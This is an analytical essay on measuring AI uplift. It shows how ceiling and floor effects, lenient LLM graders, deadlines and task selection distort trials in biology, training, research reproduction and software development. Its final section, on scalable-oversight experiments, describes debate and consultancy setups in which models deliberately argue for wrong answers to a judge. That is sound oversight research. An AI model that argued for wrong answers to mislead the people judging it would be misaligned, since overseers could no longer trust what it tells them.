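Zhang and colleagues checked for this with edit distance, the number of statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer. The group with AI was closer to the correct answers on all three multi-select sets, at every half-hourly check. The advantage of AI therefore does not depend on the all-or-nothing rule, although the size of the ratios probably does.

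Extending the time limit by an hour would probably have done little to lift the control arm off the floor. At the half-hourly checks, scores in the treated arm rose over time on most sets, while control scores barely moved. The novices in the control arm seem to have been stuck rather than working steadily towards the answers.

### A null result in the middle of the scale

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which AI made no significant difference, even though its baseline of 58 percent was well within the responsive range. The team gave both arms the published paper on which the problem was based and two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues think this probably left less room for uplift, because participants had to interpret one paper instead of searching for the right literature. Scale AI's summary of the study gives the same explanation.

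This is an example of the decisive obstacle described in the earlier section on difficulty. If finding the paper is the hard part and AI is good at finding papers, giving everyone the paper removes the problem AI would have solved. It also raises the baseline, but the null result is not a ceiling effect, because over 40 percent of the marks were still available. A participant without AI similarly wrote that an AI model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved finding and summarizing information.

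The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a supplied paper would make the arms more alike but would not by itself put the control arm ahead, as it was on three of the six parts. The treated arm did significantly better on one part, and the arms scored the same on the first. The AI may have helped with some parts and misled people on others. The team also accidentally left a required instruction out of the final part, and some models refused to answer. With 15 participants, the comparison had 80 percent power only for a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, so it could have missed a fairly large benefit.

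A study could test this explanation by giving the paper to a randomly chosen half of each arm. If the explanation is right, AI would help the people who had to find the paper themselves much more than those who were given it.

### What the models scored alone

A person who copied a model's answer to every question would, on average, get the model's own score. The model-alone score is therefore a guide to headroom, the improvement still possible above the treated arm's score. On MBCT, novices with AI scored 25.3 percent and a model alone scored 49.2 percent. The novices could have gained about 24 points by using the models better, while the remaining 51 points required something the model could not supply by itself. On LAB-Bench, the gap between aided novices and the model was about 18 points.

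For VCT, a rough substitute comes from Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025), which tested 27 models. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the novices, scored twice as high as expert virologists on the questions without images. Experts averaged about 22 percent on the full test, which suggests a score of around 44 percent for o3, compared with 27.7 percent for novices with AI.

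The novices had better answers within reach and often did not submit them, so a low score in the treated group need not mean that a task is too hard for the aid. In the notes that treated participants wrote, 83 percent mentioned checking what a model had told them, and about half expressed doubt about which model to trust. Checking is normally sensible, but novices have little to check the answers against, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Uplift could therefore grow without any improvement in the models if people learned when to rely on them.

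Comparing participants with the best model is somewhat unfair, because participants did not know in advance which model would do best. On HPCT, novices with AI matched the average model. The question format may also have differed between participants and models, since Zhang and colleagues describe testing the models with multi-select questions even on sets they list as single choice.

People using AI can also score higher than the model alone, because they can combine models, search the web and notice mistakes. On HLE, novices with AI scored 27.8 percent and the best model 21.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions. But the HLE set had only 18 questions, so the lead amounts to about one question. A few participants also found HLE questions posted in full online, so the team stopped collecting data on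 that set early.

### Why saturated benchmarks would have been poor choices

Model-alone scores also help identify tests that have become too easy. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025 and found that the most common type was the publicly described benchmark. Models were approaching perfect scores on most of these and clearly outscored human experts, though in early 2023 they had mostly scored below them. VCT was the main exception.

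A test on which a model alone scores high can still work for an uplift study if unaided novices do badly on it, since a rise from 20 to 95 percent would be easy to detect. But many saturated benchmarks ask for facts that people can look up. Ho and Berg describe one of the most widely used, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, as testing hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way. Novices with a search engine and 90 minutes might score 80 percent on such questions. A model that raised their score to 95 percent would produce a ratio of only 1.2, and a much better successor could add no more than five points. Four-option questions would narrow the range further, because guessing alone would score 25 percent on average.

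However, whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which questions are used and how they are marked. Ho and Berg counted the commonly used parts of LAB-Bench as largely saturated, yet the model scored only 60.5 percent on Zhang and colleagues' 28 LAB-Bench questions. Those questions may have come from harder parts of the benchmark, and multi-select marking would also have lowered the score. To find out whether a test leaves enough room to see a difference, researchers need to try the model on their own questions, marked as they will mark people's answers.

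### From hard questions to practical work

Choosing hard questions makes a difference detectable, but it does not make that difference relevant to laboratory work. With models of the same period, Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit in their laboratory trial. A floor effect explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results. The interval for the laboratory odds ratio extended to about 3.0, which excludes Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 4.16 but slightly overlaps the lower end of their interval.

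Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what makes practical work difficult. They describe the problem and list the possible answers, whereas someone at a bench has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out the possibilities. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes it as central to effective experimentation, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach it better than text does.

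Ho and Berg consider VCT more informative than the other common benchmarks because it targets tacit knowledge about solving practical problems. But a written test cannot measure physical skill, the kind of tacit knowledge people acquire by doing. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of this skill, since expert virologists do not seem to regard it as a much bigger obstacle than other obstacles. They also point out that real projects need equipment and facilities, which existing evaluations barely test.

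Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how their results translate to a physical laboratory, but they also write that AI may be materially lowering the barrier posed by "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their scores support the claim about expertise, at least for answering difficult questions. Supporting the claim about tacit knowledge would require evidence from people doing laboratory work, on tasks that enough of them can finish for a difference to show.

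## Two training studies in which scores reached the top

In the biology studies, scores mostly clustered at the bottom of the scale. In two training studies from 2026, they reached the top. One study found no significant difference between groups. The other found a significant difference even though one group had almost no room left to improve.

### A writing task with mostly perfect scores

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, grouped the employees into 194 pairs and randomly assigned half of the pairs to each arm. Everyone had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, so the experiment compared ways of using AI rather than access to it.

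Everyone did two tasks on the same day. In the pair task, partners had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Control pairs worked however they liked, while treated pairs had to discuss the plan on a video call and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. In the individual task, each person wrote a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and the environment. Beforehand, the control arm had standard training in Copilot's features, and the treated arm had training in using AI as a "thought partner".

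OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini graded every document three times, and the team used the median score. On the pair task, control pairs averaged 15.6 out of 22 points and treated pairs averaged 10.7, a highly significant difference. On the individual task, the control arm averaged 17.3 and the treated arm 18.1, a difference that was not significant (*P* = 0.223). Of the 210 individual documents, 143 (68 percent) scored 20 out of 20.

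The control group averaged 17.3 out of 20, so training could have raised the average by at most 2.7 points. Farach and colleagues calculated that they had 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is 1.4 points on this task. To have an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result, the training would have had to close about half the gap between the control average and a perfect score.

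### Easy task or lenient grader

Scores can pile up at the top because the task is easy and most people do excellent work, or because a lenient grader gives full marks to work that does not deserve them. Researchers can fix the first problem by setting a harder task, and the second by marking more strictly, even after the trial is over.

One grader's scores cannot distinguish between these causes. A model that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to human and AI graders shows why. If a grader gives a piece of work either c or c + 1 on some criterion, the log-odds of the higher mark are

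ln(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ,

where θ is the quality of the work, ρ the grader's severity, δ the difficulty of the criterion and τ the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. If only one grader marks the work, a lower ρ has the same effect on every score as a lower δ or a higher θ. When a second grader marks the same documents on the same criteria, θ and δ are the same for both, so a consistent gap between their scores reflects their severity.

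Farach and colleagues had eight trained people mark a sample of documents without knowing which arm each document came from or how the model had scored it. Two people marked each of 61 documents. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 percent, the lowest possible score on the task, to 100 percent, the highest.

| Task | Range of scores | Human average | Model average | Human position | Model position |
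|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair task | 2–22 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 38% | 59% |
| Individual task | 4–20 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 49% | 83% |

The human raters scored the individual task 11 percentage points higher than the pair task, so the individual task may have been somewhat easier, although the two rubrics are not strictly comparable. But the model grader scored the individual task 34 points higher than the human raters did. Human marking would have put the average near the middle of the scale, so most of the ceiling effect seems to have come from the model grader.

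The team's other checks could not have revealed this. A larger model, GPT-4o, graded 176 of the documents, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 and an average gap of 0.34 points with GPT-4o-mini's. But two models can agree because both grade leniently. Grading each document three times does not help either. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark student essays repeatedly and found that averaging the marks made them more stable but not more accurate. The models' severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, even though their scores correlated about equally well with human scores.

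Language models can grade more leniently or more harshly than people. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) reports a model that was more lenient than human raters, while *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave essays lower scores than people did. Researchers therefore have to check their own grader on their own rubric. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays marked by people were enough to correct most of the error that calibration could remove.

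Calibration cannot recover differences between documents that have all received the top score. Suppose a lenient grader adds 8 points to the score a document deserves and stops at 20. Documents that deserve 13 and 16 both get 20, and subtracting 8 afterwards gives both of them 12. Someone has to mark them again to recover the difference. The gap between model and human scores did not differ significantly between the arms, which is only partly reassuring. Equal leniency favours neither arm, but it can still push scores in both to the ceiling and shrink the difference between them.

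*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises researchers never to run significance tests directly on a model grader's scores, but to correct the analysis with a smaller set of human marks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar correction, with confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from the human-marked sample. These methods can correct an average, but if the model gives most documents the same score, nearly all the information about how those documents differ comes from the human marks.

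Human marks can also be unreliable. Farach and colleagues report that their human raters used more of the scale than the model did, but some of that spread was probably noise. On the individual task, two people marking the same document had a weighted kappa of only 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Stricter human marking would have removed the ceiling, but with such low agreement the trial might still have missed a moderate effect. A second marker can also show that a model ranks the work differently from people, which correcting for leniency would not fix. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model grader's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of three human raters on one task, but at less than 0.2 on the other two.

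### Full marks as a yes-or-no outcome

Because so many scores were at the maximum, Farach and colleagues also compared how many people in each arm got full marks on the individual task. In the control arm, 76 of 123 people (62 percent) did, compared with 67 of 87 (77 percent) in the treated arm. The odds ratio was 2.07, with an interval from 1.12 to 3.83 (*P* = 0.022).

The team chose the average score as the main outcome in advance and chose the split at 20 after seeing the ceiling. They say so and call the result exploratory. They did not register the study, so outsiders cannot check which decisions came first.

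It was reasonable to split the scores at 20, because 68 percent of them were 20 and the team did not have to search through many thresholds to choose that one. If the team's usual correction is applied to this test together with the other two comparisons of grades, its *P* value is 0.033.

The odds ratio hardly changes if the threshold is 19 or 18, but this consistency gives the result less support than it appears to. Only three documents, all from the control arm, had either of those scores, so the three thresholds are almost the same test. At a threshold of 17, the odds ratio falls to 1.61 and is no longer significant (*P* = 0.131).

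The paper also misleadingly describes the effect as higher quality at the top of the distribution. Two thirds of documents got full marks, so the split separates the bottom third from the rest. In the treated arm, 23 percent missed full marks, compared with 38 percent in the control arm. The published averages imply that those who missed full marks scored about 11.7 in the treated arm and 12.9 in the control arm, which partly explains why the difference in averages was less clear.

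Document length may explain some of the effect too. The model tended to give longer documents higher scores, and adjusting for length reduced the difference in averages from 0.77 to 0.21 points. The odds ratio of 2.07 is not adjusted for length. The treated arm's longer documents may have been better, or the model may have rewarded length itself.

The most serious problem is missing documents. No individual document was submitted by 71 of the 194 people in the control arm and 107 of the 194 in the treated arm. As a share of everyone assigned, 39 percent of the control arm and 35 percent of the treated arm got full marks, which reverses the order among those who submitted. That comparison is also flawed, because some people left the event before the task began, and the treated arm had just been through a frustrating pair task in which many partners could not connect.

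Farach and colleagues calculated how much the missing documents could affect the result. They assumed that the treatment never made anyone more likely to submit, and removed 36 control documents to equalize the submission rates. The remaining control group would be 10 percentage points ahead if all 36 had missed full marks, while the treated arm would be 31 points ahead if all 36 had received them. The time of day could also have affected the results, because the control arm worked in the morning and the treated arm in the afternoon. The yes-or-no result is a good reason to test the training again with stricter grading, but it doesn't overturn the null result.

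### A security test with four questions

The second study, *Routing Cybersecurity Awareness Training by FFM Personality Trait*, is the comparison of ordinary and personality-matched training mentioned earlier. Its 74 participants were UK adults. They answered four multiple-choice questions before the training and four different ones afterwards, with 10 marks for each correct answer.

| Score after training | Ordinary training (40 people) | Matched training (34 people) |
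|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 14 | 14 |
| 40 | 17 | 20 |
| Average | 30.75 | 35.88 |
| Variance | 104.55 | 24.96 |

(The published table lists only 13 people with 30 marks in the matched group, but the average and variance fit 14.)

The result was significant despite this ceiling (one-sided *P* = 0.003), but the best and worst scores in the matched group differed by a single question. The average advantage of 5.13 marks is equivalent to about half a question.

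More questions would have helped even if they had been no harder. The matched group answered 90 percent of the questions correctly. At that rate, if all questions were equally difficult and the answers independent, about 65 percent of people would get full marks on a four-question test, but only 11 percent would on a 20-question test. Adding harder questions would be more efficient.

### Why a narrow spread is a warning

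The two groups' variances were almost equal before the training, at 96 and 90, but differed by a factor of 4.19 after it. An aid that adds the same number of marks to everyone leaves the variance unchanged. When scores approach the maximum, people with low scores can still gain a lot but people with high scores cannot, so the scores move closer together. A much smaller variance in the better-scoring group can therefore indicate a ceiling, and readers can spot this from a table of standard deviations without the individual scores. A simulation in *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* illustrates that the variance is also more sensitive to a ceiling than the average is.

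But a ceiling is only one possible cause. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) lists others, including treatments that help some people more than others and people who do not follow the treatment. In one example, the scores of people given online therapy for depression varied less at four months. The therapy had helped severely depressed people most, which would narrow the spread of scores on any scale, and the scale's lower limit may also have narrowed it.

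The difference in variance between the groups in the security study may also have more than one cause. For four equally difficult, independent questions, the variance of the score is 400p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. This gives 71 for the ordinary group, which got 77 percent right, and 37 for the matched group, a ratio of about 1.9. The observed ratio was more than twice that. The matched training may really have helped the weakest people most, or chance may have widened the difference in variance because the groups were so small.

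Scores can have a narrow spread far from the end of a scale. In *Clinical characteristics of patients with Alzheimer's disease and caregiver burden*, one group of caregivers had less than half the standard deviation of another, and the paper takes this as a sign of a floor effect. But that group's mean was 34 and its lowest score was 12, while the other group's scores went down to 0.

Conversely, scores can pile up at a ceiling while the spread stays wide. In the Gap experiment, the standard deviations on the individual task were 3.4 in the control arm and 3.6 in the treated arm, although the treated arm had the larger share of perfect scores. The documents that missed full marks scored far enough below 20 to keep the spread wide. Researchers should therefore report the share of people at each end of the scale as well as the standard deviation.

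### Is the advantage understated?

Simulations in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* show how a ceiling could have hidden part of the advantage of matching, as the security study claims, although the simulated studies measured the same people twice. With 50 people, the same spread of scores both times and a true effect of half a standard deviation, the estimated difference was about 14 percent too small when 10 percent of scores hit the ceiling, and 38 percent too small when 30 percent did.

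In the same simulations, when the two sets of scores had unequal spreads, the ceiling produced a difference even though the true averages were the same. The ceiling lowers the wider set's average more, because that set has more very high scores. If ordinary training really left people more varied in skill, the ceiling could have exaggerated the advantage of matching.

The study's effect size of 0.62 is the difference between the groups divided by their pooled standard deviation. Dividing instead by the ordinary group's standard deviation, which the ceiling compressed less, gives 0.50. The paper presents 0.62 as above the usual range of 0.3 to 0.5 for security training, but 0.50 is within that range.

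The study gave the ordinary training to the first 40 people who contacted the researcher and the matched training to those who came later, so the groups may have differed from the start. The paper argues that differences in prior knowledge cannot plausibly explain the result, because the groups had similar scores before training. But the 95 percent interval for the difference in those scores (matched minus ordinary) runs from about −3.6 to 5.5 marks, so the data do not rule out an initial gap as large as the final one. The study also had no group with deliberately mismatched training, so the benefit could have come from the new formats instead of the match with personality.

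Attrition may have contributed to the ceiling. Of 112 people approached, 38 dropped out, probably because they had to change their phone's security settings to install the app. Those who stayed were probably more technically confident and may have found the questions easier than most people would.

The study also can't show how much anyone learned. The pass rate in the ordinary group rose from 15 to 77.5 percent after one video, but the tests before and after it used different questions, and nobody had checked that they were equally difficult. Both tests asked about finding a USB stick and about a person who wants to enter a secure area without using a card, so the first test may have prepared people for the second. A group that took both tests without training would have shown how much scores rise from practice or easier questions alone.

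## Timing the work when success no longer separates the arms

In the training studies, harder tasks or stricter marking could have brought scores down from the ceiling. Researchers can also keep an easy task and record how long people take. Suppose 98 percent of people repair a fault without an assistant and 99 percent repair it with one. By the earlier formula, a trial would need about 2,400 people per arm to detect that difference. Suppose the assistant also cuts the typical time from 40 minutes to 25, and about two thirds of people in each arm finish within a factor of two of that arm's typical time. A trial would then need about 34 people per arm to detect the difference in time.

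Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of time, because an aid is more likely to save a share of the time than a fixed number of minutes. On the log scale, halving the time on a 20-minute task counts the same as halving it on a six-hour task. But timing helps only if most people finish. In the laboratory trial, the average time to success hardly differed between the arms on tasks that few people completed.

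### CORE-Bench and the trial that followed its saturation

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) can reproduce published research. At its hardest level, an agent receives a paper's code, data and instruction file. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the benchmark after agents began scoring near the maximum. The researchers found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could answer without reproducing the paper, with four tasks in both groups. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to run into these faults. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent solved all 39 and several others solved 38. Nadgir and colleagues argue that such a test can still separate agents on other measures, though developers often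 replace it with a harder one. For example, one agent that solved 38 tasks cost about 60 percent less to run than another with the same score.

They then ran a small uplift study on similar work. Five of the paper's co-authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person worked on ten papers, five with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and five with only ordinary web search. Each paper had two or three attempts, at least one in each condition, for 50 sessions in total. The team assigned people and conditions at random within these limits, and nobody attempted a paper they had seen while selecting papers for the study. Each session could last up to three hours.

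The analysis gave every paper and every person a separate baseline, so that the comparison would not be distorted because some papers take longer or some people work faster. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it (*P* = 0.002). The published standard error implies a 95 percent interval of about 1.6 to 2.8.

| Measure | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
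| Sessions that matched the published result | 15 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Sessions that reached the three-hour limit | 5 | 0 |
| Matches among sessions that finished in time | 15 of 20 | 18 of 25 |
| Obstacles left unresolved | 11 of 60 | 2 of 114 |

The success rates of 60 and 72 percent were in the responsive range, so this study had no ceiling effect, but it was too small to detect a difference of 12 percentage points. If the sessions are treated as independent, Fisher's exact test gives a *P* value of about 0.55. The same 50 sessions gave a clear result for time taken, because a duration carries more information than a pass or a fail.

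The gap in success rates also seems to come from speed. Five of the ten failures without the agent were sessions that ran out of time. Among finished sessions, 75 percent of those without the agent and 72 percent of those with it matched the published result, so there is no sign that the agent made finished work more accurate.

Nadgir and colleagues also compared how people and agents recovered from obstacles such as missing files and incompatible software. In 39 cases, a person and an agent met the same kind of obstacle on the same paper. The agent recovered better in 11, the person did in six, and they tied in 22. A split of 11 to six could easily be chance. The totals in the table favour the agent more strongly, but they are hard to compare because the agents' logs included many small obstacles that people did not record. The team also found the obstacles in the logs with help from GPT-5.4,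 the same model that had done the work.

The study has two larger limits. The participants knew when they had the agent and were co-authors of the paper, so their expectations could have affected how they worked. The team published the session logs, so others can look for signs of this. The team also could not check correctness, because nobody had verified what each paper's code should produce. When a session gave a different number from the published one, the mistake could have been in the paper, the code or the attempt. Someone who accepted a wrong answer early would appear faster, which could distort a comparison of speed.

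In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, a person started the agent and it then did all the work. The factor of 2.11 therefore mostly compares an agent's pace with a person's. The agent may have reduced the person's own effort by much more.

### Deadlines and fixed delays

A deadline cuts off the slowest attempts, so researchers don't know how long those attempts would have taken. Suppose five people without AI would need 60, 100, 140, 180 and 300 minutes to repair a fault. Five equally able people use an AI system that halves everyone's time. Another five use a system that doesn't help the two fastest but lets the other three finish in 110 minutes each. The researchers stop everyone after 120 minutes.

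| Average time in minutes | Without AI | AI that halves every time | AI that helps only the slowest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 156 | 78 | 98 |
| Unfinished attempts recorded as 120 minutes | 104 | 72 | 98 |
| Finished attempts only | 80 | 60 | 98 |

The first system makes people twice as fast, but the measured speedup shrinks to 1.44 if the researchers record unfinished attempts as 120 minutes, and to 1.33 if they count only finished attempts. Counting only finished attempts also makes the second system seem to slow people down, because the average rises from 80 minutes without AI to 98 with it. The higher average includes the three slower people, who don't finish without AI. Timing only the successes therefore compares different kinds of people, despite random assignment.

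The researchers could instead count how many people finish within two hours, which gives two of five without AI, four of five with the first system and five of five with the second. The deadline then sets the difficulty of a pass-or-fail task, since everyone would succeed with a six-hour limit and nobody would with a 20-minute limit.

Nadgir and colleagues recorded unfinished sessions as 180 minutes and did not adjust for the deadline. They describe their estimate as conservative because all five sessions that reached the deadline were done without the agent. If each of those sessions had taken six hours to finish, the ratio would have been roughly 2.4 instead of 2.1.

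The agent may also be unable to shorten part of the time, which hides gains on short tasks. The papers in the study could need up to about 45 minutes of computing. Suppose that reproducing one of them takes 100 minutes by hand, including 30 minutes of computing, and that the agent reduces the total to 47 minutes, in line with the observed ratio. The rest of the work then falls from 70 minutes to 17, a factor of about 4. On a 40-minute task with the same 30 minutes of computing, an equally helpful agent would save only 7.5 minutes, and the ratio would be 1.2. Researchers can avoid this by recording waiting time separately. Computing time is not always fixed, though, because in one session the agent ran two repeats in parallel, and together they took about as long as one.

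### Experienced developers with early-2025 tools

Software developers usually finish what they start, so researchers often measure their speed. In an early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, with or without GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Becker, Rush and colleagues cite the result as a 56 percent speedup in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), but they object that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled material in the model's training data.

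A trial at METR used real work. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, split where possible into pieces of two hours or less, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. They reported their own times, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the work.

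Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had predicted AI would shorten the tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a 39 percent reduction, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

The researchers would have learned little from a pass-or-fail score, because developers worked on each task until they were satisfied with it. Time was a reasonable measure here because review held the work to a high standard in both conditions, which was not possible in the CORE-Bench study. The developers also defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look productive by splitting the AI-assisted work into more tasks.

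The predictions helped correct for differences in task difficulty. The raw average time was 34 percent longer with AI, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder by the developers' own estimates. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19 percent. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, so the developers could judge which tasks would take longer, even though they were wrong about the effect of AI.

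Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that the slowdown was greater on the kinds of tasks developers already knew well. A ceiling can hide a benefit, which is why experts near one show small gains, but it cannot make work slower. A more likely explanation is that AI added work, since developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the rest. The result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues warned that later systems might speed up the same developers.

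### Tasks that developers kept back

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time among returning developers (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less among new recruits (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

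METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

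Leaving out a few tasks that AI greatly shortens can make a large difference to the measured time savings. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, which AI shortens by 4 percent, and one 20-hour task, which AI shortens to two hours. AI reduces the total time for all ten tasks by 49 percent. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured reduction is 4 percent.

When the coin flip ruled out AI, some developers also left submitted tasks unfinished, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the times recorded without AI would be too short, as in the two-hour example. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

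*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis of the same data, found speedups of 5 to 25 percent depending on the tasks and developers, compared with about 6 percent overall. To show how much selection might matter, it combined some of the higher figures into a deliberately high scenario of 20 percent, which was not the analyst's best guess.

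METR listed several alternatives, including shorter experiments with better pay and tests of AI agents working alone. The agent tests avoid the problem of unwilling participants, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Another approach was to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The pilot randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

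This design solves several of the earlier problems. Participants cannot choose their tasks, and nobody has to work without AI. Nobody has to finish before the deadline either, because the researchers look for the moment when one group matches the other's final result. But a single task gives little evidence about other work, and the pilot compares two models rather than work with and without AI. The measure could also hit a ceiling if both groups came close to the fastest possible program.

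### Uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

Even when a trial times work perfectly, its result depends on which tasks it includes, because people change what they do when AI makes some work faster. In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the work they would have chosen without AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose once they have AI. Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output becomes when they can change their mix of tasks.

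In METR's example, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Without AI, a document and a code change take an hour each. With AI, a code change takes half an hour.

| Set of tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 4 documents, 4 code changes | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| New: 4 documents, 8 code changes | 12 | 8 | 50% |

The uplift in value should lie between the old-task and new-task figures. The old-task figure is too low because it leaves out what the engineer gains by using the saved time for extra code changes. The new-task figure is too high because it counts all eight code changes at the hour each used to take, although the engineer would not have made all eight if each still took an hour. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, the uplift in value is 41 percent.

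The gap between these measures of uplift widens as the AI improves. If AI cuts a code change from five hours to one, the same value formula gives an uplift of 67 percent on old tasks, 124 percent in value and 200 percent on new tasks. For a task that nobody could do without AI, the time without it is infinite, and so is the uplift on new tasks. The ratio of success rates has the same problem when nobody in the control arm succeeds.

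This order holds only if people choose their tasks to produce as much value as possible and correctly judge how much AI helps with each one. METR acknowledges that the order could reverse in practice. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so people can badly misjudge how much it helps.

The distinction helps explain why studies of the same tools can disagree. Some participants in METR's second trial said that they now attempted different kinds of tasks because of AI, but many withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most. The tasks left in the trial were probably closer to their old work, so a small speedup in the trial is compatible with a larger gain in value outside it.

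Estimates by people who use AI all day are likely to have the opposite bias. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined AI use at the company. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that employees with the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the previous year, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, since progress also depends on computing power and on work that AI does not speed up. But the employees were probably thinking of their current tasks, some of which they would never have attempted by hand. Outsiders cannot examine the difference closely because Anthropic redacted most of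 the evidence that the assessment describes as most informative.

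## Experiments on helping a judge: keeping a gap between unaided and best performance

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, and many experiments on it are in effect uplift studies. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, answers questions with or without help from other models, and researchers compare the judge's accuracy under the two conditions.

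Some of this help is deliberately wrong, unlike the help in most uplift studies. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary use of AI, because people often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

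The questions must be too hard for the unaided judge, because otherwise help could add little. The researchers must also know the right answers so that they can score the judge. They therefore need a gap between the judge's unaided performance and the best available performance, which usually comes from an expert or someone with better information.

### Two ways to create the gap

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions alone or while chatting with a model. One group answered exam questions, many on specialist subjects, from the MMLU benchmark. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test, about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story properly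 takes 15 to 30 minutes, so a five-minute limit created a gap between unaided and best performance.

In each group of five, one person did far better alone than the other four (84 percent against 57 on the exam questions, 89 against 49 on the stories). Bowman and colleagues left both out because they seemed to already have the skills that the model was meant to supply. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63 and 57 percent. The differences are too large to be luck over 100 questions, but a screening test beforehand would have preserved the gap without removing people after seeing their scores.

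*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used QuALITY, but its judges could not see the stories at all. The debaters could, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine. The team kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time, but fewer than half of hurried readers, had answered correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent.

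The table gives the results of both studies. Its last column is the share of the gap between unaided and best accuracy that the help closed.

| Study | Judge and help | Unaided | Aided | Best available | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
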